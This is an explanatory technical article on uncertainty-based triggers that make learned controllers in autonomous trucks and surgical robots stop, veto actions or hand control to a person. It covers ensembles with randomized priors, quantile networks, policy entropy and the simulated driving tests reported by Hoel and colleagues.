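# Uncertainty-based triggers for stopping autonomous vehicles and robots or handing over control

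## What is an uncertainty trigger, and what does it need to work?

An uncertainty trigger is a safety mechanism for cars, surgical robots and other machines that run on a learned controller. It estimates the controller's uncertainty about which action to take. When the estimate passes a set limit, the machine stops, switches to a prepared action or gives control to a person. Engineers add a trigger because a learned controller produces an action in every situation, even one unlike anything in its training.

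In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) describe an agent (a program that chooses actions) that has been trained only on a one-way highway. If it is put on a road with oncoming traffic, it will still output a decision "without any warning". Smaller changes, such as a speeding driver or an accident that has stopped traffic, raise the same problem.

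### Why the agent always has an answer

Hoel and colleagues trained the highway agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each result and shifts towards the actions that score higher. They did all of this in a traffic simulator, where the agent drove a 16-metre truck.

The state is the situation as the agent receives it, here the positions and speeds of the truck and of every vehicle within 200 metres. An action is something the agent can choose to do. The truck had ten actions. It could speed up gently, hold its speed or slow down gently, each while staying in lane or changing to the left or right, or it could brake hard. The reward is the number the agent receives after each one-second step. Driving fast added a small amount to the reward, a collision and driving too close to another vehicle each subtracted 10 points, and starting a lane change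 subtracted 1. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to an action.

A good policy has to look further than the next second, so the agent tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which Hoel and colleagues set to 0.99. A reward a hundred steps away therefore counts about 0.37 times as much as one now. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the learned estimate of this total if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. A neural network takes the state as input and outputs ten Q-values, one per action, and the policy picks the action with the highest one.

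The warning is missing because the network returns ten Q-values for any state, and one of them is always the highest. If a car is coming head-on, the network still computes all ten, using weights trained on one-way traffic. A Q-value doesn't show how much experience it is based on, so an estimate of 50 looks the same whether it rests on thousands of similar states or is pure extrapolation.

Much of the work on surgical robots uses imitation learning instead. The agent gets no reward and learns from recordings of an expert to produce the action that the expert would have taken. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* that this suits tasks for which a reward is hard to specify but demonstrations are available. Their agent learned to insert a suturing needle from about 100 demonstrations, performed in a simulator by a script with access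 to the needle's exact position. Reinforcement learning does occur in surgical robotics. For example, the review *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* describes a system that steers a flexible needle with a form of Q-learning, which its developers tested in simulation and on a synthetic liver. But an agent that learned only by imitation has a policy and no Q-values, so any estimate of its uncertainty has to come from the actions it proposes. It has the same weakness as the highway agent, since a network that maps camera images to movements will output a movement for any image.

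### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so more data would reduce it. The agent's uncertainty about the oncoming car is epistemic, because practising on two-way roads would have given it a basis for its estimates. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains however much data the agent has. On the same highway, the agent cannot observe what the surrounding drivers intend. After millions of training steps, it may know very well how often drivers in the next lane pull out, but it still cannot tell whether a particular driver will.

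In a suturing task, Empleo and colleagues induced epistemic uncertainty by making the robot drop the needle and by moving the camera to an angle absent from the demonstrations. Measurement noise is aleatoric, as is the variation that arises when a task has several good solutions. For example, if experts pass an obstacle on the left as often as on the right, collecting more demonstrations will not help predict which side the next expert will choose.

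A trigger for unfamiliar situations should respond to epistemic uncertainty, but the two kinds of uncertainty can look alike from outside. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks for the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. Empleo and colleagues describe an example from suturing. Far from the suture point, many paths are valid, so the networks propose different movements. Close to it, the proposals converge because the needle has to enter at one spot. The early disagreement could mean that the task allows many paths or that the networks have no good basis for choosing one, and the amount of disagreement doesn't show which. Empleo and colleagues leave open how to tell the two apart.

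### Score, threshold and response

An uncertainty trigger has three parts. The score is a number that should go up with the machine's uncertainty. The threshold is the value above which the score counts as too high. The response is what the machine does when the score exceeds the threshold.

Hoel and colleagues compute a score for each of the ten actions from the disagreement among an ensemble's Q-values. They set the threshold above the scores they saw during test drives in familiar traffic. Empleo and colleagues compute one score for the whole situation from the disagreement among the movements their networks propose. They also run the policy in familiar scenes first, then use a statistical test to decide whether a new score fits the familiar range. The runs that engineers keep out of training and use to choose the threshold are called the calibration set.

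Responses differ in how much they take away from the agent:

- Veto one action. The highway trigger strikes out every action whose score is too high, and the agent takes the best of the rest. It might lose the lane change and keep the option of slowing down behind the vehicle ahead.
- Use a fallback action, a fixed or separately designed action that replaces the agent's choice. If the veto leaves the truck with nothing, it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 metres per second squared.
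- Stop. For a road vehicle the aim is a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that it should reach when it cannot continue.
- Ask a remote operator, who helps from a distance while the vehicle keeps control. Remote support has become ordinary enough to need a vocabulary: SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists terms for it among the main additions to the industry's standard.
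- Hand over fully, so that a driver, a surgeon or a remote operator takes control.

A trigger can veto individual actions only if each action has its own score. If there is a single score for the whole situation, as in the suturing system, the trigger cannot identify a second-best action, so it can only leave the agent in control or remove it from control.

Neither group relies on the trigger alone for safety. Hoel and colleagues expect that a real vehicle would also need a safety layer, and that the trigger might only reduce how often that layer is needed. Empleo and colleagues designed a separate filter that keeps the needle tip inside a fixed region around the wound, regardless of how much the networks disagree.

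### Four outcomes and two error rates

Any single run, a drive or a suture, ends in one of four ways:

| | The run would have failed | The run would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | correct alarm | false alarm |
| Trigger does not fire | missed failure | correct silence |

The false-alarm rate is the share of otherwise successful runs in which the trigger fires. The missed-failure rate is the share of failing runs in which the trigger has not fired by the time of the failure. A later alarm counts as a miss because it cannot prevent the damage, such as a needle tearing tissue. Lowering the threshold makes the trigger fire more often, which reduces missed failures but increases false alarms.

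Once a trigger has stopped a car, nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed. Researchers therefore let the agent carry on after the alarm, or replay the same scene in a simulator with the trigger switched off. Empleo and colleagues let the agent carry on. Their system is meant to return control to the surgeon, but in the tests they only displayed the alarm and let the policy continue, so they tested detection without a surgeon taking over.

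It also matters that the rates are measured per run rather than per moment, because a trigger that rarely gives a false alarm at any one step can still interrupt a large share of operations. The suturing detector applies its test before each new batch of movements, at a significance level of 5 per cent, which allows roughly one false alarm in twenty familiar situations. If the tests were independent, a run with twenty of them would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure is probably lower, because each moment in a suture resembles the next and the tests are therefore not independent.

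An alarm can also correctly identify an unfamiliar situation but wrongly predict failure. When Empleo and colleagues abruptly moved the suturing pad, the detector flagged an unfamiliar state while the policy kept correcting its aim and trying to insert the needle. If the policy would have succeeded, the alarm counts as false in the table, even though the state was unfamiliar.

### Who receives control

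In road vehicles, who must respond when the system cannot go on depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person is driving, with assistance, and must be ready at every moment. At level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and a "fallback-ready user" takes over when it cannot go on. If that person fails to respond, the vehicle may stop in its lane. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that the level 3 user gets some time to prepare, whereas a level 4 system never falls back on a driver. Level 4 and level 5 systems must reach a minimal risk condition by themselves, and a level 5 system must do so wherever it drives. These roles describe what the design expects of people, whether or not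 they do it, so someone who has stopped watching the road under adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

Surgical robots have an autonomy scale modelled on the one for cars, but a level 4 surgical robot always has a surgeon to turn to, while a level 4 car has no driver to turn to. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues say that the surgeon never gives up control at levels 0 and 1. At level 2, the surgeon specifies a task and hands control to the robot for that task. At level 3, the robot also plans the task, and the surgeon approves the plan. At level 4, the robot plans and carries out a whole sequence of tasks, and the surgeon can take back control at any time. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) includes an uncertainty trigger in its own definition of level 4: if the robot's uncertainty exceeds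 the limits for guaranteed safety, it may temporarily hand control to the surgeon. Only at level 5 must the robot handle everything alone. The paper's 2023 search of US Food and Drug Administration records found 49 surgical robots, none above level 3: 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. At levels 2 and 3, most earlier systems switch control according to the stage of the task. Empleo and colleagues propose that the switch should also depend on uncertainty.

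### Three conditions for a useful trigger

The score has to rise early enough for the response to prevent the failure. Hoel and colleagues' truck travels at up to 25 metres per second. At that speed, it needs about 78 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared, and it can travel another 25 metres before braking begins because it makes only one decision per second. If the score first crosses the threshold when a stationary car is 60 metres ahead, the truck will hit the car even though the alarm was correct.

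The score also has to stay low when there is no need to stop or hand over control. Braking hard on a clear highway endangers the drivers behind, and a surgeon who has to take over during routine stitches gets little benefit from the automation. An ensemble can cause false alarms when its models disagree for harmless reasons, such as choosing different paths that are both good.

Finally, the response has to be safer than letting the agent continue, and even a perfectly accurate score cannot ensure that. In the example of the oncoming car, suppose the trigger works perfectly and the truck brakes hard in its lane. Braking lessens the impact, but the truck is still in the other car's path, and a swerve that the trigger blocked for being unfamiliar might have been better.

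## How is uncertainty read from a value function or a policy?

An uncertainty trigger can compute its score from a controller's Q-values or from the actions the controller proposes. All the experiments below used reinforcement learning in simulators, except those with the suturing system of Empleo and colleagues, which learned by imitation and so has no Q-values.

### An ensemble with randomized priors

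A Q-value network learns by correcting one estimate with another. After each step, the training program computes a target, which is the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

It then adjusts the weights to move $Q(s,a)$ towards the target. A deep Q-network (DQN), the standard version of this method, uses one network and so gives one number per action. To measure disagreement, Hoel and colleagues trained ten networks for their highway truck and made them differ in two ways.

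The ten networks learn from different data. Each has its own replay buffer, which stores the past experiences it learns from, and every new experience enters each buffer with a probability of 0.5. If something has happened to the truck a thousand times, every buffer holds about 500 examples of it, and the networks learn much the same thing. Their outputs are likely to differ for something that has happened only once, because only about five of the buffers contain it.

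Splitting the data this way can't make the networks disagree about anything that no buffer contains. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes an environment in which the agent has not yet received any reward. Both halves of the data then contain only zero rewards, so each network may learn to predict zero everywhere. The networks would agree perfectly even about states the agent has never visited.

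The remedy is to add a randomized prior function to each network, which is a second network with random weights that training never changes. Network $k$ of the ensemble then estimates

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

where $f_k$ is the trainable part, $p_k$ is the fixed part and $\beta$ sets how much the fixed part counts. The truck's networks used $\beta = 50$.

Suppose the correct Q-value in a familiar state is 10, and the fixed parts of two networks output 0.2 and −0.1 there. Multiplied by 50, these contribute 10 and −5. Training moves the outputs of the trainable parts to 0 and 15, so both networks estimate 10. In an unfamiliar state, the fixed parts output different numbers, say −0.1 and 0.3, which contribute −5 and 15. The trainable parts have not been trained to offset these contributions. If they still output about 0 and 15, the two estimates are about −5 and 30.

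Osband and colleagues show that for linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure gives exactly the spread that Bayesian statistics prescribes, but there is no such proof for deep networks. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) point out that a finite ensemble is not guaranteed to give meaningful estimates for extreme inputs. The trainable parts might happen to generalise in a way that cancels the priors.

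Osband and colleagues also used uncertainty to make agents explore rather than stop, since an agent that is unsure about a place has a reason to go there. In one test, an agent had to swing up a pole and balance it. It received a small penalty for every movement and a reward only when the pole was upright and centred. Only the ensemble with priors ever achieved a positive total reward. The priors therefore create enough disagreement about unseen states to change what an agent does, though the test doesn't show whether that disagreement would come early enough for an alarm. A later paper, *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), puts the prior on the process that generates the data.

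An early alarm also requires each network to learn from its own target. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2 without a reward, and the agent is very uncertain about the value of state 2. The value of state 1 is then just as uncertain. If one network values state 2 at 20 and another at 5, they will learn to value state 1 at about 20 and about 5, so the disagreement spreads back to the earlier state. If both networks learned from a common target of 12.5, they would agree about state 1, and the trigger could not detect the uncertainty until the agent reached state 2. Hoel and colleagues followed Osband and colleagues in giving each network its own target.

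Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained the same kind of ensemble to take a truck through an intersection, with $\beta = 300$. If $\beta$ is too small, the networks give similar outputs even in unfamiliar states, and if it is too large, it is hard to train them to offset their fixed parts. In familiar traffic, however, the choice of $\beta$ had a fairly small effect, and even $\beta = 0$ gave reasonable driving, so testing only there won't reveal that $\beta$ is wrong for the trigger.

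### Dividing by the mean

Once the ensemble has produced its Q-values for an action, Hoel and colleagues turn them into a score with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q_1(s,a),\dots,Q_K(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q_1(s,a),\dots,Q_K(s,a)}$$

In familiar traffic, the coefficient for the truck's chosen actions settled at about 0.01 after roughly four million training steps. Hoel and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 0.02.

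If five networks give an action the Q-values 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.0 and 10.0, the standard deviation is 0.063 and the mean is 10. The coefficient of variation is then about 0.006, well below the threshold. Subtracting 9.5 from each value leaves the standard deviation at 0.063, so the networks disagree as much as before. But the mean falls to 0.5, which raises the coefficient to about 0.13, more than six times the threshold.

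A small change in the reward is enough to cause such a shift. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.99, taking 0.095 off the reward at every step lowers every Q-value by

$$0.095 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.095}{1 - 0.99} = 9.5$$

Since every action loses the same 9.5, the best action stays the best, so the agent behaves as before and only the trigger changes. The highway task is close to this case because Hoel and colleagues excluded the last experience of each timed-out drive from the buffers so that the agent would treat the drive as endless. A collision still ended the drive, so the shift would be smaller for actions that lead to a crash.

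A fixed threshold on the coefficient can also allow different amounts of disagreement between the networks within a single drive. The truck earns at most 1 point per second for speed, so its Q-values can't exceed 100. At a mean of 100, a threshold of 0.02 allows a standard deviation of 2. If the truck is stuck behind slow traffic and the mean is 20, it allows only 0.4. The trigger becomes stricter when the prospects are poor, which might be welcome but isn't something the engineers chose. If the mean is negative, the coefficient is too, so it always passes the test "less than 0.02", however much the networks disagree. An engineer would at least have to use the mean's absolute value, and even then the coefficient becomes very large when the mean is near zero.

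In their 2021 work, Hoel and colleagues stopped dividing by the mean and used the variance of the Q-values. In the intersection task, the truck got 10 points for crossing, lost 10 for a collision or a near miss, and received nothing in between, so mean Q-values near zero are to be expected. Adding a constant to all Q-values doesn't change the variance, but rescaling the rewards does. If the engineers multiply all rewards by ten, the standard deviation grows tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, while the coefficient of variation stays the same. Hoel and colleagues note that their thresholds and $\beta$ depend on the size of the rewards.

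A threshold is therefore tied to the reward function and discount factor it was chosen for. The 0.02 from the highway task is no guide to a sensible limit in another task, and a team that adjusts its rewards has to choose the threshold again even if the driving looks the same.

### Quantile networks and the spread of returns

The return is the discounted sum of future rewards. The ensemble measures how much its networks disagree about the average return, but not how much the return itself can vary. For example, a truck's training might include many cases of pulling out at a blind intersection, which usually works and sometimes ends in a crash. All ten networks could then agree on the average return even though the action is risky.

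To capture this aleatoric uncertainty, Hoel and colleagues used a method from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The network takes an extra input $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return, $Z_\tau(s,a)$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the output should be the value that the return falls below in 10 per cent of cases. Averaging over all values of $\tau$ gives the ordinary Q-value.

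The network learns this from unequal penalties. For $\tau = 0.1$, training penalises an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The estimate therefore falls until only about a tenth of the outcomes lie below it. According to *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025), an earlier method learned a fixed set of quantiles, and later variants added a constraint that keeps them in order, so that the estimate for 10 per cent can't be higher than the one for 20 per cent.

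The uncertainty score is the variance of the estimated returns $Z_\tau(s,a)$ across 32 evenly spaced values of $\tau$. Hoel and colleagues show a case in which a car approaches the intersection slowly because the car ahead of it has just turned off. The agent driving the truck predicts that the slow car will turn off too and would choose to go, but the estimated returns include a small chance of a collision, and their variance is 12. For comparison, a return that is 10 with a probability of 97 per cent and −10 otherwise has a variance of 11.6. Any threshold below 12 makes the truck stop at the intersection.

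Engineers can also use quantiles to build caution into the policy, by training the agent to maximise the average of its worst outcomes, say the lowest half, instead of the average of all outcomes. The agent then needs no fallback, but engineers must retrain it to change how cautious it is, whereas they can change a trigger's threshold at any time.

The spread of returns is a poor guide to whether a situation is unfamiliar, and Osband and colleagues use a coin to explain why. After many flips with equal numbers of heads and tails, an observer is nearly certain that the probability of heads is one half, so almost no uncertainty from ignorance remains. A network that learns the distribution of outcomes will still put half its weight on heads and half on tails, however many flips it sees, because the spread of its output reflects the coin's randomness. In a state it has never seen, the network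 extrapolates, and the distribution it outputs can easily be narrow.

### Ensemble Quantile Networks

Hoel and colleagues combined the two methods in an algorithm called Ensemble Quantile Networks. It trains ten quantile networks, each with its own buffer and its own fixed prior:

$$Z_{k,\tau}(s,a) = f_{k,\tau}(s,a) + \beta\, p_{k,\tau}(s,a)$$

Every action now has a grid of estimates, with one row per network and one column per value of $\tau$. The order of averaging decides which uncertainty comes out:

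$$\text{aleatoric} = \mathrm{Var}_\tau\big[\,\mathrm{mean}_k\, Z_{k,\tau}\big] \qquad \text{epistemic} = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\,\mathrm{mean}_\tau\, Z_{k,\tau}\big]$$

Suppose three networks each predict three quantiles of the return, and all three predict 2 if things go badly, 10 if they go normally and 18 if they go well. The averages over the networks are also 2, 10 and 18, which have a variance of 43, so the aleatoric uncertainty is high. Each network's mean is 10, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

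Now suppose that each network predicts a fixed return, with no variation due to chance, but one predicts 2, another 10 and another 18. The nine numbers are the same as before. The average over the networks is 10 at every quantile, so the aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The networks' means are 2, 10 and 18, so the epistemic uncertainty is 43. Pooling all nine numbers into one score would therefore give the same result for a gamble the agent understands well as for a situation it doesn't understand.

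The algorithm has one threshold for each kind of uncertainty. If both variances for the best action are below their thresholds, the truck takes that action. Otherwise, a backup policy stops the truck before the intersection if it still has room to brake. If it doesn't, the backup policy follows the agent's recommendation, because stopping in the middle of the intersection may cause a collision.

### Why entropy measures indecision

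Many reinforcement learning agents choose actions from a policy that gives each action a probability. The obvious score for such a policy is its entropy:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s) \ln \pi(a|s)$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. With two actions, entropy is highest, at 0.69, when each has a probability of one half, and falls to 0.06 when one has a probability of 99 per cent. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) proposes using entropy to detect unfamiliar states. Its hypothesis is that training lowers entropy in the states the agent encounters, because acting well usually means not acting randomly, but leaves it higher in other states.

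Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, give several reasons to doubt that a policy's entropy measures its uncertainty. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that trains a policy together with a network that estimates the value of each state. If two actions are equally good, a well-trained policy may give each a probability of one half, so its entropy is high even though it has nothing left to learn. PPO also often includes a bonus for random behaviour during training, so the entropy depends partly on how large a bonus the engineers chose. For continuous actions such as joint movements, the policy in their experiments learned only the average movement for each state, with the same spread in all states. The entropy of such a policy never changes from state to state, so it can't be used as a warning.

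The reverse error, in which a policy strongly favours one action in a state absent from its training data, is more dangerous. A policy network computes a raw score for each action, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If two actions have logits of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88 per cent. With logits of 20 and 0, it gets almost 100 per cent. In most standard networks, the gap between logits tends to keep growing as the input moves further from the training data, because the network's outputs continue in a straight line beyond the data. Charpentier and colleagues cite a proof that standard policies become overconfident on extreme inputs for this reason.

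Entropy measures a policy's indecision, or how evenly it spreads probability across the actions. A single policy's probabilities don't show how much training data they are based on, so entropy can't measure ignorance. When Bykovets and colleagues tested entropy on four Atari games, it separated unfamiliar screens from familiar ones about as well as random guessing.

When a policy's entropy is hard to calculate, an engineer can estimate it by drawing several actions for the same observation and measuring how far apart they are. This estimate has the same weakness as entropy itself. A policy that is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right will produce widely scattered samples even in a situation it handles well.

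### Disagreement between policies

Comparing several policies gives a better measure of ignorance. Two policies that both assign 50 per cent to left and 50 per cent to right don't favour either action, but they agree with each other. If one policy instead assigns 99 per cent to left and the other assigns 99 per cent to right, each strongly favours one action and they disagree almost completely. Averaging the probabilities before computing entropy hides this difference, because the result is 0.69 nats in both cases.

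Bykovets and colleagues therefore compute the standard deviation across the policies for each action and average it over the actions. For discrete actions they use the logits, so the arbitrary zero point is a problem again. Adding the same number to all of a policy's logits doesn't change its probabilities. A policy with logits 2 and 0 behaves exactly like one with logits 7 and 5, yet the standard deviation between them is 2.5 for each action. Comparing the probabilities instead would avoid this.

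Monte Carlo dropout is a popular way to avoid the computation needed to train several policies. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but here they leave it on, run the same input through the network several times, and use the variation between the outputs as the uncertainty score. The method works on Q-values as well as policies. In the version Charpentier and colleagues tested, each pass gives a mean and a spread for the Q-value. The average spread estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

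Osband and colleagues prove that this variation can't reflect the amount of data. If every training example appears a thousand times, the best solution under dropout training stays exactly the same and the outputs vary just as much, so an agent with a thousand times the experience would look no more certain. They admit that the proof is "somewhat contrived", since nobody trains on exact copies, but it still shows that the problem arises because the engineer fixes the share of missing units in advance. Later versions of dropout learn that share from the data, which helps, but nothing guarantees how close they get to the right answer.

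Adding an uncertainty estimate can also make the agent worse at its task. PPO learns best from experience gathered by its current policy, but when Bykovets and colleagues trained an ensemble of four on shared experience, each policy had to learn largely from what the others had done. On a simulated four-legged robot, ordinary PPO scored 5,190 points, the ensemble 989 and Monte Carlo dropout 2,471. Masksembles, a compromise that uses a small fixed set of partly overlapping subnetworks, scored 4,885. Sharing experience harms Q-learning much less, because it can learn from actions that another policy chose, and the highway ensemble earned slightly more reward than the single DQN.

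### Ensembles of diffusion policies

The suturing system of Empleo and colleagues is an ensemble of diffusion policies. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and turns them step by step into a sequence of movements that suits the camera image. Because of this random start, the same image can lead to different movements, so the policy can learn several good solutions to a task.

This makes the disagreement between networks harder to interpret. Suppose five networks have all learned perfectly that the needle can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1) with equal probability. If an engineer draws one movement from each network, the result might be −1, +1, +1, −1, +1. The networks seem to disagree strongly although they have learned the same thing. If the engineer instead averages 100 movements from each network, the averages will all lie near zero, typically within about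 0.1. Any much larger difference between the averages would mostly reflect a difference between the networks. Ensemble Quantile Networks similarly separates the spread within each network from the differences between the networks' averages.

However, averages can hide disagreement between networks. Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead. A network that always goes straight (0) has the same average action as one that goes left or right with equal probability, even though only the first always heads for the obstacle. A safer score would compare the full sets of samples.

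### What else moves the critics

In systems with a separate policy, the networks that estimate values are called critics. How much they disagree depends on several things besides how familiar a state is.

Networks in an ensemble start from different random weights and see their data in a different order, so they differ somewhat even where data is plentiful. In a well-behaved ensemble, this difference shrinks during training. Charpentier and colleagues checked for this on three simple control tasks. The epistemic uncertainty of their dropout and ensemble agents rose or failed to settle, although the agents kept training in the same environment. The coefficient in the highway study did settle, but rising Q-values in its denominator could explain part of its fall. The intersection study offers better evidence, since its score has no denominator and still fell during training. It used randomized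 priors and separate buffers, whereas Charpentier and colleagues describe a plain ensemble of independent networks.

Critics can also disagree about familiar states. The simulated four-legged robot of Bykovets and colleagues starts every run slightly above the ground, yet the critics disagreed strongly about this state. While the robot is in the air, one action is about as good as another, and the disagreement seems to reflect physical instability more than a lack of data.

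Training methods can also reduce disagreement on purpose. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, wanted to cure overestimation, the tendency of Q-values to come out too high. It arises because the target uses the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two is 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the remaining case, which makes 10.5 on average. The next update builds on that inflated number, so errors can accumulate. Soffair and Katz take the lowest critic's estimate and subtract a further amount in proportion to the critics' disagreement:

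$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\,(Q_{\min} - \alpha\,\sigma_Q)$$

Here $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation across the critics and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In simulated walking tasks with stored data, the penalty improved average performance and lowered the critics' disagreement. A threshold chosen for critics trained without the penalty would therefore be too high for critics trained with it. All the critics also learn from the same target, which limits how far uncertainty about later states can spread back to earlier ones.

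Their results also show that critics can agree even when the policy is poor. When the data came from an untrained agent, the critics for a simulated running robot agreed closely with or without the penalty, but the resulting policy scored only about 17, compared with 78 for one trained on near-optimal data. Soffair and Katz suspect that all the methods had settled on similar, poor policies.

Overestimation also lowers the coefficient of variation, which makes the trigger less sensitive. If it adds 10 to each of the five Q-values in the earlier example, the mean doubles and the coefficient drops from 0.006 to 0.003. Hoel and colleagues reduced the overestimation with Double DQN, in which one copy of the network selects the best next action and another copy estimates its value.

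### What the methods cost

Hoel and colleagues trained all their agents on desktop computers and reported the hours:

| Method | Highway, 2020 (5 million steps) | Intersection, 2021 (3 million steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Single DQN, no uncertainty estimate | 36 | 12 |
| Quantile network | – | 24 |
| Ensemble of ten with priors | 72 | 72 |
| Ensemble Quantile Networks | – | 96 |

Ten networks took twice as long to train as one on the highway and six times as long at the intersection. Both increases were less than tenfold because the computer trained the networks in parallel. The intersection networks were much larger, with 256 units in each fully connected layer instead of 64, which may have left less capacity for parallel work. Hoel and colleagues did not try to make their code fast, and they had noted in 2020 that another implementation of a bootstrapped ensemble added only 20 per cent to the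 training time.

When a training method already uses several critics, computing their disagreement takes little extra time. In eleven of the twelve settings that Soffair and Katz timed, computing it and applying the penalty changed the average training time by 3.2 per cent or less. In the other setting, training took 18.6 per cent longer.

The machine also has to compute the score every time it makes a decision. Entropy needs no extra passes through the network, because the policy has already produced the probabilities. Masksembles needs a single pass. Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network, but it needs a separate pass for each sample. An ensemble of ten with priors needs twenty passes, ten through the trainable parts and ten through the fixed ones. This is feasible for a truck that makes one decision per second with small networks. Diffusion policies need far more computation,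 because each sample takes several passes. With ten passes per sample, 100 samples per network and five networks, a single score would take 5,000 passes, and a surgical robot would need a new score before each batch of movements.

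## Have uncertainty triggers prevented collisions in driving tests?

Uncertainty triggers have prevented collisions in simulated traffic, both in emergencies that researchers picked by hand and over hundreds of randomly generated drives. Where researchers also measured travel time, trips took longer because the vehicles often waited when they could have gone. All the agents below learned by reinforcement learning, and none drove a real vehicle.

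### A stopped car and a speeding car

The earliest of these tests used Hoel and colleagues' highway truck, on a simulated three-lane road with 25 cars. The cars' preferred speeds ranged from 15 to 35 metres per second. Slower cars started in front of the truck and faster ones behind it, so the agent had to decide when to overtake. Every 50,000 training steps, the researchers ran the agent on the same 100 test drives of up to 100 seconds each. The ensemble of ten networks soon completed all of them without a collision. A single DQN also reached that point, but it occasionally crashed later in training.

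Hoel and colleagues then tested the trained agent in situations absent from its training. They kept the threshold at 0.02, about twice the usual coefficient of variation in familiar traffic. In various encounters with an oncoming vehicle, the coefficient stayed above 0.2, ten times the threshold. They report only the coefficients for these encounters, so it is unclear whether braking would have kept the truck from colliding.

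They describe two other situations in full. In one, a car has stopped after an accident in the truck's lane, 300 metres ahead. The truck is travelling at 25 metres per second and can't change lanes because of slower vehicles in the centre lane. The cars in training had preferred speeds of at least 15 metres per second, so the agent had no experience of a stationary car. The DQN braked too late to avoid a crash. The ensemble would also have crashed if it had followed its Q-values, which were highest for keeping the current speed. But when the stopped car came within the truck's 200-metre sensor range after four seconds, the score immediately crossed the threshold and the truck braked hard. The truck needs about 100 metres to stop from its top speed, so it had about 100 metres to spare.

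In the other situation, the truck is stuck behind a slow vehicle while a car approaches from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second, 20 faster than any car in training. The truck takes four seconds to change lanes and cannot abort the manoeuvre. Since its top speed is 25 metres per second, the car gains at least 120 metres in that time unless it brakes. The DQN pulled out and caused a collision. The ensemble also gave changing lanes the highest Q-values, but the uncertainty score for that action was above 0.025, so the trigger blocked it. The truck instead stayed in its lane and braked gently, which scored about 0.015. Once the car had passed, the score for changing lanes fell below the threshold and the truck overtook.

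The veto worked better here than an emergency stop would have, because it blocked one dangerous action for a few seconds without making the truck brake hard in front of faster traffic.

Neither case gives an error rate, though. The trigger was off during the 100 familiar test drives because the scores were still changing during training, so nobody knows how often the truck would have braked hard on an ordinary highway. Even rare false alarms would matter, since each drive contains up to 100 decisions. If the truck braked needlessly at one decision in a thousand, independently each time, almost one in ten drives with 100 decisions would include an unnecessary emergency stop.

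Hoel and colleagues also chose the unfamiliar situations to illustrate what the trigger can do. In both cases they describe in full, the agent crashes without the trigger, and the uncertainty score rises early enough for the trigger to act. Two cases chosen this way can't be used to estimate the missed-failure rate, which is how often an agent crashes while its score stays low.

### Switching the trigger on in ordinary traffic

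A second study from the same year, *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020), did run the trigger in familiar traffic. It simulated a car, driven by a trained agent, that approached an intersection at 10 metres per second. Up to four other cars came along the crossing road, with preferred speeds between 8 and 12 metres per second. A quarter of them stopped at the intersection, and the rest drove through regardless of what the agent did. The agent chose four times a second whether to go first, give way or follow one of the other cars.

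The agent was again an ensemble of ten networks with randomized priors, scored by the coefficient of variation. The score averaged about 0.04 in familiar traffic, and 99 per cent of the values were below 0.15, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.2. This was ten times the threshold for the highway task, which had different rewards. If every action scored above 0.2, the car gave way and could brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, twice its normal limit and about as hard as tyres allow on a dry road.

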